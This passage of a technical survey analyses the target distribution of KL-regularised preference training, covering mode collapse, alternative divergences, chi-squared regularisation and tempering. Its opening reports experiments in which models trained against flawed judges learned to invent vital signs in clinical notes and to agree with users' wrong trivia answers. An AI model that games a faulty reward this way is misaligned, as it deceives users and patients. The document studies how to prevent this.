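In one experiment, a model with 4 billion parameters wrote clinical notes from transcripts of medical visits. The judge scored the notes for completeness and tended to reward those with invented vital signs. GPT-5.6 Terra labelled eight notes in place of the expert, and another model used these labels to rewrite the judge's criteria. The researchers then trained the note-writer with DPO, three times for each way of choosing the eight notes.

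| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Labels on the reference model's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Labels on envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The envelope prevented the damage but improved quality by only 0.007. No physician checked the notes.

In the other experiment, which computed everything exactly, a model answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer. It could give only the correct answer or the user's, and it was wrong 3.1% of the time. Tilting it towards a judge that rewards agreement, at β = 0.25, raised the error rate to 37.7%. The rate was still above 33% after 256 labels on the model's own answers, compared with 2.1% after 256 labels on answers drawn from the envelope. Labelling both answers to all 58 questions took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from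 the model.

The simpler method of labelling samples from π_j, the model one would get by training against the faulty judge, was also sufficient in both experiments. The envelope worked better when the judge overrated several rare responses by different amounts. It should also help when the judge underrates common responses, because π_j then rarely produces the responses that need checking.

Sampling from the envelope can take a lot of computation. The direct method draws from π_j and rejects some of the draws. In the clinical experiment the researchers tuned this method to accept about 80% of draws, but in one small simulation it would have needed about 240,000 draws for each accepted one. A model can instead be fine-tuned to produce envelope samples, but Dandapanthula and colleagues have demonstrated this only in cases where they could list all the responses. Other remedies keep the labels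 unchanged and change the target, for instance with a chi-squared penalty or by tempering.

### Protection against an adversary

There is also a sense in which the tilt is the best possible answer to an unreliable reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, rewrite penalised training as a game. The developer chooses a policy, and an opponent then subtracts an amount Δ(y) from the reward of each response, within limits. For a single prompt, the result is

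$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \min_{\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r-\Delta] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big]\le 1$$

To see why, let q be the reference model tilted by Δ/β. Because KL(π‖q) cannot be negative, any allowed Δ averages at most β KL(π‖π_ref) under the policy. The opponent reaches this maximum by choosing Δ = β log(π/π_ref).

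The penalised objective J is therefore the policy's worst-case mean reward, and π* is the policy that maximises it. In the three-response example at β = 1, always answering C has a mean reward of 2 under the original reward but only 0.391 after the opponent changes it. The target's mean reward falls from 1.350 to 1.027. At the target, the opponent's best move lowers C's reward and raises those of A and B until all three equal 1.027, so the developer has no reason to prefer one response to another.

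The limit on Δ determines which errors this covers. It allows large errors on rare responses, which is where reward models are least reliable. But if the reward model overrates one response and is right about all the others, the average of e<sup>Δ/β</sup> exceeds one. An opponent who lowers one reward has to raise others. For errors outside the limit, a weaker guarantee follows from the same argument:

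$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r-\Delta] \ge \beta\log Z - \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big]$$

In the opening example, both terms on the right are 0.169, so the guaranteed true reward is 0, which is what every policy achieves there. If Δ has a heavy upper tail, the last average is infinite and the result guarantees nothing. The result is also only a lower bound on the true reward, so a policy can meet it and still fall far short of the best policy for the true reward.

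### Learning the reward from tilted samples

Bounded rewards help in another way. If all rewards lie between −B and B, the weight e<sup>r/β</sup> and its average Z both lie between e<sup>−B/β</sup> and e<sup>B/β</sup>, so

$$e^{-2B/\beta} \le \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} \le e^{2B/\beta}$$

Every response with non-negligible probability under one of the two distributions then has some minimum probability under the other. A developer can therefore collect comparisons from the current target, refit the reward and tilt again without adding exploration. Researchers call such methods "greedy", although they still sample from a soft distribution.

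*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* analyzes how fast greedy methods learn. Wu and colleagues had shown in 2025 that total regret over T rounds grows only like log T when regret measures the distance to the full target π*. The newer analysis measures regret only on the response that the fitted reward ranks first, and this total stays below a constant for any T. With n comparisons from the reference model, the expected regret falls exponentially in n. The top response is easier to learn than the whole distribution because small errors in the reward don't change which response ranks first.

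The theorems behind that argument assume that the true reward is among the reward functions under consideration, and that in each of these functions the best response leads by some minimum margin. Such a margin is doubtful in free text, where a slight rewording is often just as good. The constants can also be enormous. In the online bound, the number of rounds before learning takes hold grows like e<sup>8B/β</sup> for pairwise comparisons. With B = 1, this factor is about 3,000 at β = 1 and more than 10<sup>34</sup> at β = 0.1.

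Regret fell much faster than that in a simulation with six possible responses and a 25-parameter reward. For β of 1, 0.5 and 0.33, the total regret levelled off after about 100 comparisons. With data from the reference model alone, an exponential curve fitted the decline in regret better than one proportional to 1/n.

These results cover errors from having too few comparisons, but not errors from a bias shared across the comparisons. If labellers favour flattering answers, collecting more of their comparisons will only make the reward model fit that preference more closely.

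## Does the target itself favour a narrow set of answers?

Language models often give less varied answers after reinforcement learning. The target π* may itself be narrow, so that even a model that matched it exactly would repeat itself. Fixing that requires a different objective. Or the target may be varied and training may miss it, for instance because the network can't represent it, in which case the training needs to improve. We can examine the target without training anything, because its formula gives the exact odds between any two responses.

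### Correct answers with equal rewards

As the odds formula showed, responses with equal rewards keep their reference odds at every β.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, a common one with a reference probability of 30% and a rare one with 2%. The remaining 68% goes to wrong answers. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0.

| β | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Wrong answers |
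|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (reference) | 30% | 2% | 68% |
| 1 | 52.6% | 3.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.5 | 72.8% | 4.9% | 22.3% |
| 0.2 | 92.4% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| approaching 0 | 93.75% | 6.25% | 0% |

The common answer is 15 times as likely as the rare one in every row, so however far a developer lowers β, the rare answer never becomes as likely as the common one. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make this one of their two main arguments that the objective itself produces output with little variety. They call a target multimodal only if every high-reward response has a high probability, and no row of the table meets that standard.

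The reference model doesn't meet it either, so "collapse" is a misleading word for this case. The target divides probability among the correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model does. The rare answer is three times as likely as under the reference model, so repeated sampling would find it after 16 attempts on average instead of 50.

Dymetman cites several studies in which reinforcement learning with a verifier raised the success rate of single attempts but lowered the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds, sometimes to below that of the original model. The exact target can't cause this drop, because its success rate on every prompt is at least that of the reference model, so its chance of at least one success in k attempts is also at least as high. The drop must come from training that doesn't reach the target or from the way the model generalises to new prompts.

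### Answers with unequal rewards

The target can be narrow when rewards are unequal. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 1 and 0.9, the target at β = 1 favours the higher-reward answer by only 1.1 to 1. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, it favours that answer by e<sup>100</sup> to 1, or about 2.7 × 10<sup>43</sup> to 1.

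*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the target gives a nonzero probability to everything the reference model can produce. The proof is right that these probabilities are not zero, but the worse answer here has a probability of about 4 × 10<sup>−44</sup>, so in practice it will never be sampled.

If the better answer is also the rarer one, β decides which of the two dominates. Setting their target probabilities equal gives

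$$\beta = \frac{r(y_2)-r(y_1)}{\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}$$

GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a small simulation with two peaks. The common peak had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and the other had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula gives a switch at β ≈ 0.132. As predicted, the optimised policy favoured the common peak at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward peak at β = 0.10. Both peaks are well represented near the switch, but at β = 0.01 the higher-reward peak is about 10<sup>10</sup> times as likely as the common one.

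Odds between two single texts can exaggerate how narrow a target is, because many slightly worse answers can together outweigh a better one. At β = 0.01, the target makes an answer with reward 1 22,000 times as likely as an answer with reward 0.9 if the reference model gives both the same probability. If there are 10,000 different answers with reward 0.9, each as likely as the best one under the reference model, together they keep 31% of the target's probability. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* claims, in the abstract of its 2026 conference version, that common settings tend to concentrate the target on "a single high-reward region". A region can contain many texts, so the claim is compatible with a good deal of variety in wording.

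### Does the direction of the KL divergence matter?

Textbooks describe reverse KL divergence as mode-seeking and forward KL divergence as mass-covering. Suppose we fit a single bell curve to a distribution with two separate peaks. Reverse KL heavily penalises a curve that puts probability where the distribution has almost none, so the best curve covers only one peak. Forward KL heavily penalises missing a peak, so the best curve stretches over both. Some developers have therefore replaced the usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), with KL(π_ref‖π) in the hope of more varied output.

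GX-Chen and colleagues give two reasons why the intuition doesn't carry over. First, it depends on a curve too simple to fit both peaks. A flexible model can fit both, and then both divergences reach zero for the same distribution. Second, the penalty in preference training compares the policy with the reference model, not with the target, so changing the penalty also changes the target.

We can find the new target with the argument used before, that at the optimum no small move of probability between responses improves the objective. Apart from a constant, subtracting β KL(π_ref‖π) adds β Σ π_ref log π to the mean reward. So r(y) + βπ_ref(y)/π(y) must be the same for every response. Calling this value Λ gives

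$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where Λ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. This is no longer an exponential tilt, but responses with equal rewards still keep their reference odds. For the pair with rewards 1 and 0.9, the better answer gets these shares:

| β | Penalty KL(π‖π_ref) | Penalty KL(π_ref‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
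| 0.1 | 73.1% | 70.7% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 95.2% |
| 0.001 | practically 100% | 99.5% |

GX-Chen and colleagues are right that both targets concentrate as β falls. They also claim that variety depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities, and much less on the type of KL, but this understates the difference in the last two rows. When β is small, the worse answer's share shrinks in proportion to β under the forward penalty but exponentially in 1/β under the usual one. At β = 0.001, a user would see the worse answer about once in 200 attempts with the forward penalty and almost never with the usual one.

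They also prove that training with the forward penalty doesn't amount to minimising a forward KL divergence to any fixed target. So the textbook description of forward KL may not apply even to a model that is too simple to match its target.

### Adjusting the rewards to even out the target

Since the target depends on both the rewards and the reference probabilities, a developer can choose rewards that cancel differences in the latter. GX-Chen and colleagues call their version mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). It sets a threshold τ for a good response, picks as the anchor z the good response that is most likely under the reference model, and changes the rewards to

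$$\bar r(y) = \begin{cases} r(y) & \text{if } r(y) < \tau\\[2pt] r(z)+\beta\log\dfrac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} & \text{if } r(y)\ge\tau\end{cases}$$

Multiplying π_ref(y) by exp(r̄(y)/β) then gives every good response the same weight, so they are equally likely under the target. In the earlier example at β = 0.2, the rare correct answer gets a bonus of 0.2 × log 15 ≈ 0.54. The two correct answers then have probability 49.6% each, and the wrong ones have 0.8% in total.

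The change has drawbacks. It erases all differences in reward above the threshold, so an answer that barely qualifies becomes as likely as the best one. It also weights each text equally rather than each idea, so a solution with many acceptable wordings gets more probability. Preference matching has the same problem with near-copies. Clumsy text that passes the threshold gets as much weight as good prose. In practice, the method adjusts rewards only for responses the model has just sampled, so the bonus can't help a correct answer that the model never samples.

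In the simplest experiment, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, had to produce a random number, either 1 or 2, and received a reward of 1 for either answer. With ordinary rewards, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers in all but one of the runs across several values of β. In most runs this was 1, which the starting model preferred. With MARA, the model gave both numbers about equally often in many runs.

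MARA clearly helped, but this isn't the failure the theory describes. The exact target keeps the starting model's odds of answering 1 rather than 2, so unless those odds were already extreme, a model that gives only one of the numbers has not reached the target.

A second experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat requests with a learned reward. The average number of functionally distinct answers to a test prompt was 4.01 before training and 3.88 after standard training with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each sampled response with the others. With MARA it was 4.14 under the usual penalty and 4.62 under the forward one. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the 4.62 is clearly higher than RLOO's result. Another measure of diversity, based on differences in meaning, was lower for every trained model than for the untrained one. MARA's answers scored higher on quality, with averages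 of 1.45 and 1.60 from a reward model not used in training, against 1.28 for RLOO.

For drug design, GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, a reinforcement-learning method for models that write chemical structures. In four comparisons of five runs each, the number of unique high-scoring molecules rose by about 4 to 12%. But the molecules were not more varied in structure. The number of structurally separate groups fell from 67 to 59 in one comparison and changed by at most one in the others. Finding more high-scoring molecules is useful when each evaluation is expensive, but it is weak evidence of broader coverage.

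### The filtered model

The last row of the first table is an example of the filtered model, which is the reference model conditioned on a correct answer:

$$p_*(y) = \begin{cases}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/p & \text{if } y \text{ is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

We can sample from the filtered model by drawing answers from the reference model and discarding the wrong ones. Among all distributions that are always correct, the filtered model has the lowest KL divergence from the reference model, equal to −log p, where p is the reference model's success rate. For binary rewards, the target approaches the filtered model as β goes to 0.

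When β is exactly 0, all distributions that are always correct tie, as in any pure reward maximisation. For any positive β, however small, the filtered model scores the highest of these. Dymetman therefore warns against taking the limit before comparing the candidates.

The filtered model's advantage can be tiny, though. A policy π that is always correct scores lower on the objective than the filtered model by β KL(π‖p<sub>*</sub>). If there are ten equally likely correct answers, giving only one of them lowers the objective by β log 10 ≈ 2.3β, which is 0.0023 at β = 0.001. A model that gained a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy by repeating one answer would score higher overall. The target is as varied as we could reasonably ask, but at small β the objective hardly penalises a loss of that variety.

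Dymetman also shows that the target approaches the filtered model in only one direction of KL divergence. On every correct answer, the ratio of p<sub>*</sub> to π* is 1/μ, where μ is the target's success rate, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_*\,\|\,\pi^*) = -\log\mu$$

This is 0.105 nats at a success rate of 90% and 0.001 nats at 99.9%, and it approaches 0 as β does. In the other direction, KL(π*‖p<sub>*</sub>) is infinite at every positive β, because the target always gives some probability to wrong answers and the filtered model gives them none.

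The same is true of any ordinary language model, because a softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. A developer therefore can't train towards the filtered model by minimising KL(π‖p<sub>*</sub>), which is infinite for every such model. KL(p<sub>*</sub>‖π) is finite, and minimising it means fine-tuning on the reference model's correct answers.

### Training without a KL penalty

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, study a simple case in which the policy chooses among K good options with reward 1 and one bad option with reward 0. They prove that REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, preserves the initial proportions among the good options at convergence if it is trained with a KL penalty toward the initial policy. They present this as a limitation, since training can't make the good options more evenly spread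 than they were at the start. But the theorem also shows that training doesn't make them less evenly spread, contrary to what the phrase "designed to mode collapse" suggests.

Without the penalty, both REINFORCE and GRPO provably end up on a single good option if the steps are small enough. Each time the policy samples a good option, the update makes it more likely to sample that option again. Since all the good options have the same reward, nothing pushes the policy back toward the others.

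Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that this can happen even without the randomness of sampling. They follow the exact gradient of the expected reward for a softmax over outcomes and find that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where a is an outcome's reward minus the current average. If two outcomes have the same above-average reward, the likelier one gets the larger push and pulls further ahead.

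Sinha and colleagues conclude that the ratio grows exponentially. This is too strong for correct answers with exactly equal rewards. Such answers have an advantage over the average of 1 minus the success rate, which shrinks as wrong answers disappear, so the ratio grows more slowly. Suppose two correct answers start at 30% and 20% and a wrong one at 50%. In a numerical solution of the equations, the ratio between the correct answers grows from 1.5 to about 5 by the time the error rate reaches 1%, and to nearly 40 at 0.01%. The policy still collapses, but slowly, and sampling noise adds to the effect in real training.

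They also argue that a KL penalty merely opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. When rewards are equal, Dang and colleagues' theorem implies that any positive β is enough once training has converged, but a real run may stop long before that. With a weak penalty, the odds can drift far from the reference model's early on and may return too slowly to matter. Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the estimated probability of its outcome, which changes the objective so that it no longer leads to the tilt.

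### Measured correctness and variety

Measuring variety requires deciding when two correct answers count as different. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, October 2026) introduced ModeBench, a set of tasks in which a program checks each answer and identifies which solution it is. The tasks are graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles, short Python functions, algebra and meal planning. The paper measures variety as the probability that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions. In the earlier example with a common and a rare correct answer, this probability is 12% at every β and 50% with MARA.

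After reinforcement learning, the variety of Qwen2.5-3B's answers fell in 14 of 15 comparisons (three training algorithms on each of five tasks). Before training, the model could solve 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, the number was as low as 22. The main training loss, as described, has no KL term, so the theorems about training without a penalty predict this result.

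Leading commercial models also repeat themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each and got all 1,024 answers right, but gave an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem. We can't tell whether reinforcement learning narrowed its answers or whether they were already narrow, because we don't have the same measurement from before that training.

d'Aliberti and colleagues tested the KL penalty by training a 0.5-billion-parameter model at several values of β. A larger β preserved more variety but lowered the chance of getting at least one correct answer in eight attempts. They compared this with replay, in which the developer stores one example of each correct solution found during training and keeps training on all of them equally. The checking program identifies the solutions, so ten wordings of one solution count once, which avoids the near-copies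 problem in MARA.

Averaged over the three tasks where the starting model's variety could be measured, the KL penalty gave fewer correct answers than replay at the same level of variety. It did better on the Python and meal-planning tasks, because the starting model already gave a wide range of answers there. The penalty can preserve only variety that the reference model already has, while replay is limited to solutions found during training.

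The exact target has the same variety among correct answers at every β, so the trade-off in this experiment is not a property of the target. The measured variety rose with β, which suggests that the models trained with a weak penalty had lost variety that their targets still contained.

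## Which objectives lead to a different target?

So far, the target has been an exponential tilt because the penalty was KL(π‖π_ref). Replacing this penalty changes the formula for the target. Some methods keep the exponential but change the base distribution or the reward. Others, such as best-of-n sampling, have no explicit objective, only a procedure, so we have to work out the distribution it produces.

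### The rule for other penalties

Let u(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) be the factor by which a policy changes a response's probability. An f-divergence averages a convex function f of this ratio over the reference model's responses:

$$D_f(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,f\big(u(y)\big), \qquad f(1)=0$$

Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the usual penalty, −log u gives the forward divergence KL(π_ref‖π), and ½(u − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence.

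Suppose we maximise the mean reward minus βD_f. Moving a little probability to y changes the objective at the rate r(y) − βf′(u(y)). At the optimum, this rate has the same value Λ for every response that keeps some probability, since otherwise a further move would help. Solving for the ratio gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = (f')^{-1}\left(\frac{r(y)-\Lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. For the usual KL, f′(u) = log u + 1, and its inverse is an exponential. An exponential turns the subtraction of Λ into a division, so we can collect the constant in Z. For other penalties, Λ stays inside the function. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, first print a version with a separate Z for every f, which is not correct in general, but their main theorem uses the additive constant.

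For forward KL, the rule gives the ratio β/(Λ − r) found earlier. For chi-squared it gives a straight line that stops at zero:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \max\left\{0,\ 1+\frac{r(y)-\Lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

In all three cases the ratio of target to reference probability depends only on the reward, so responses with equal rewards keep their reference odds. Changing the divergence therefore can't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one with the same reward. When rewards differ, the odds between two responses depend on Λ, and therefore on which other responses are available. Only the exponential form keeps these odds the same whatever the other responses are.

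In the three-response example, the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The targets are as follows.

| Penalty | β | A | B | C | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual KL | 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.350 |
| Forward KL | 1 | 0.212 | 0.222 | 0.566 | 1.353 |
| Chi-squared | 1 | 0.150 | 0.390 | 0.460 | 1.310 |
| Usual KL | 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.764 |
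| Forward KL | 0.5 | 0.117 | 0.132 | 0.750 | 1.633 |
| Chi-squared | 0.5 | 0 | 0.360 | 0.640 | 1.640 |

The targets are fairly similar at β = 1. When β is large, all three ratios are close to 1 + (r − r̄)/β, where r̄ is the reference model's mean reward. The chi-squared ratio equals this expression exactly until, as β decreases, some response's probability reaches zero. In the example, this happens to A at β = 0.7 and to B at β = 0.2, after which the model always answers C. The other two penalties never reduce a response's probability to zero.

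### Rare errors and lost variety

The choice of penalty matters more for rare responses and small values of β. In the earlier example, a response with a reference probability of 0.001 gets a reward of 3 from the reward model, although it is no better than the others, which all get 0. The third column below shows this response's probability under each target at β = 0.5.

The last column is about variety. Suppose there are four equally likely ways to solve a problem, and one has a higher reward than the other three, which are tied. The column shows how large its reward lead must be before the target gives it 99% of the probability.

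| Penalty | Ratio, with t = (r − Λ)/β | Flawed response | Lead needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual KL | e<sup>t−1</sup> | 29% | 5.7β |
| Forward KL | −1/t | 83% | 75β |
| Jensen–Shannon | e<sup>t</sup>/(2 − e<sup>t</sup>) | 99.8% | 3.9β + 0.2β |
| Chi-squared | max(0, 1 + t) | 0.7% | 3.9β |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average. With this penalty, a reward lead of 4.1β is enough to give a response 99% of the probability. In the scaling that Wang and colleagues use, the divergence can't exceed 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39, so at β = 0.5 even a policy with no overlap with the reference model loses only 0.69 units of reward, less than the 3 units the flawed response provides.

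Forward KL mainly penalizes a policy for dropping responses the reference model produces, and penalizes new responses very little. A policy that gives the flawed response 83% and shrinks everything else to a sixth of its former probability has a forward KL of 1.8 nats, a usual KL of 5.3 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 347. With the forward penalty, the flawed response would get about 83% however rare it was under the reference model. Forward KL thus preserves variety but leaves the model vulnerable to rare errors in the reward. Chi-squared limits the effect of these errors but allows some common responses to displace others.

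In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove a general form of the last column for the usual KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties. They group solutions into strategies, which are sets that training reinforces together. If the best strategy's lead divided by β exceeds a finite threshold, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on that strategy. The theorem requires a lead, so it does not cover equally good strategies.

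In experiments on Qwen and Phi models, accuracy dropped abruptly late in GRPO training, and a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty did not prevent it. The theorem can't explain this drop by itself, because the exact target is never less accurate than the reference model on the training problems.

### Direct preference training with other divergences

DPO works because the KL target determines the reward up to a constant. Wang and colleagues extend this to other penalties in a method called f-DPO. Solving the general rule for the reward gives r = βf′(π*/π_ref) + Λ, and Λ cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. The loss for a preference pair is therefore

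$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta f'\big(u(y_w)\big) - \beta f'\big(u(y_l)\big)\Big)$$

Recovering rewards from the policy requires f′ to be invertible and to fall to minus infinity as the ratio of policy to reference probability approaches zero, so that every response keeps some probability. The chi-squared divergence fails the second condition. Two responses with different rewards can both have probability zero under its target, in which case the policy does not determine their rewards.

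The new losses affect the preferred and rejected responses differently. Under forward KL, the implicit reward is −β/u, which starts at −β and can't rise above zero. At β = 0.1, making the preferred response more likely can therefore widen the reward gap by at most 0.1. Any further widening has to come from making the rejected response less likely.

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured accuracy on preference pairs and the variety of 25 answers to each test prompt. Self-BLEU measures how much wording the answers share, so a lower value means more variety.

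| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 |
| Halfway between usual and forward KL (α = 0.5) | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.841 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 |

They describe this as a trade-off between alignment and diversity. But guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the model with the most varied answers had learned very little about the preferences, and a model that has learned little stays close to the varied model it started from. Comparing models of equal accuracy would be more convincing.

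They also prove that fine-tuning can't change a model's calibration error by more than 2√(2KL). Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. It can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once the KL divergence reaches 0.125 nats. In their experiments, calibration error grew during training, and a larger β limited the growth.

### What chi-squared regularisation guarantees

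Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the usual KL is too weak when the preference data are fixed in advance. Their reasoning starts from the coverage coefficient of a policy:

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] = 1 + 2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

In the three-response example, C is 1 for the reference model, 1.75 for the tilt at β = 1 and 5 for the policy that always answers C. It matters because developers fit the reward model r̂ to responses from the reference model but then use it on a different policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

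$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big|\hat r - r\big| \le \sqrt{C(\pi)\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[(\hat r-r)^2\big]}$$

A small error on the reference model's responses therefore stays small for any policy with low C. A low KL divergence does not guarantee this. Moving 10% of the probability to a response that the reference model gives with probability 10<sup>−12</sup> adds only 2.4 nats of KL divergence, but it raises C to about 10<sup>10</sup>.

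The chi-squared penalty alone can give some responses zero probability, which is a problem for direct preference training. Huang and colleagues therefore add the usual KL penalty, which keeps every probability positive. Their method, χPO, is DPO with log u replaced by u + log u, plus a limit on the size of the implicit reward gap. The logarithm can have any positive weight up to 1 without changing the guarantee.

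If rewards lie between 0 and R, the mixed target multiplies a response's probability by at most about 1 + R/β, while the usual exponential tilt can multiply it by about e<sup>R/β</sup>. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are about 11 and 22,000. For low rewards, the mixed target behaves like the exponential tilt.

The main theorem compares the trained policy π̂ with any other policy π. With n preference pairs drawn from the reference model and a suitable β, it states that with high probability

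$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] \;\lesssim\; V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where V bounds the implicit reward gaps, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Unlike with DPO, the data don't have to cover every policy, only the one we compare with. Huang and colleagues also construct an example in which every β makes DPO either exploit errors in the reward or stay too close to the reference model, while χPO has a β that works.

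The guarantee holds only if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the network can represent the mixed target. The best β depends on the coverage of the comparison policy, which the developer doesn't know. Choosing β without that knowledge makes the bound grow in proportion to C instead of its square root. The factor e<sup>2R</sup> is also large, about 22,000 at R = 5. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing which policies χPO can compete with than for estimating how many comparisons a developer needs.

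### Several references and several rewards

Some changes to the objective keep the exponential form. Suppose a developer wants to stay close to K reference models at once and penalises the weighted average of the K divergences, with weights αᵢ that sum to one. The logarithms combine:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_i) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\prod_i \pi_i(y)^{\alpha_i}}$$

This is the usual penalty with a weighted geometric mean as the reference, apart from a constant. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) therefore gives the target

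$$\pi^*(y) \propto \prod_i \pi_i(y)^{\alpha_i}\; e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

and presents it as the first exact solution to an open problem. Le and colleagues had earlier solved an approximate version, in which the base distribution is a weighted harmonic mean.

With forward KL penalties, the base is the ordinary weighted average of the models. If one model gives a response a probability of 1% and another gives it 10<sup>−9</sup>, the average with equal weights is 0.5%, while the geometric mean, used under the usual KL, is about 0.0003% before normalisation. One model can nearly rule out a response under the usual KL, but not under forward KL. Letting one model rule out responses is useful if that model was trained for safety, but it is a drawback if the developer hoped to pool the knowledge of specialised models.

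The same work bounds the gap between the penalised objective and its optimum. As the number of comparisons n grows, the bound shrinks like 1/n for the usual KL and like 1/√n for forward KL. These are upper bounds, so the difference doesn't prove that learning is faster with the usual KL. Both bounds also assume a limit on how much any policy within a given KL divergence can raise a response's probability. The example with 10<sup>−12</sup> shows that this limit can be very large even at 2.4 nats.

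Combining several rewards is simpler. They add in the exponent, like the features in distributional control, so their effects on the odds multiply. With equal weights of 1 and β = 1, a safety score of −5 divides a response's odds by about 148, and the helpfulness score has to be 5 higher to make up for it. The formula doesn't determine the weights, so the developer has to decide what trade-off is acceptable.

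### Tempering the reference model

A developer can also change how much the reference model counts. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* adds a multiple of log π_ref to the reward. In the notation used here, adding (α − 1)β log π_ref(y) gives the target

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

When α is above 1, responses that are likely under the reference model count for more. At α = 0 the target depends only on the reward, and a negative α favours responses that are unlikely under the reference model. In the three-response example at β = 1, the target is (0.316, 0.310, 0.374) for α = 2 and (0.090, 0.245, 0.665) for α = 0. An entropy bonus has the same kind of effect as an α below 1.

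Tempering a whole response is different from lowering the temperature at each token. A token-level temperature adjusts each next-token distribution separately, while under π_ref(y)<sup>α</sup> the probability of a token also depends on how probable its possible continuations are.

The paper tested whether the two weights, α and λ = 1/β, can protect against a bad reward. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images, answered multiple-choice science questions with a single letter, so the researchers could sample the target exactly. An artificial reward model picked the right answer at a rate they set. The researchers tuned both weights on 200 questions with known answers, then tested those weights on 4,041 others.

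The untuned model was right 63.4% of the time when it sampled its answers, and 66.1% when it always gave its most likely one. Following the reward alone gave the reward's own accuracy, however low. The tuned mixture was generally more accurate than either. When the reward was right less than about 40% of the time, the best λ was negative, because the reward was then a good indicator of wrong answers.

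This is a clean test of the target, but the errors were artificial. A real reward model may make the same mistakes as the reference model, and the paper's analysis shows that combining models helps much less when their errors are correlated. The tuning also needs correct labels, which are scarce when people use a learned reward.

A second experiment pooled four language models to answer school mathematics problems. One model wrote up to 200 answers to each problem, and one answer was selected using a weighted sum of all four models' average log-probabilities per token.

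| Model writing the answers | Single sample | Best single score or plain sum | Tuned weights, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
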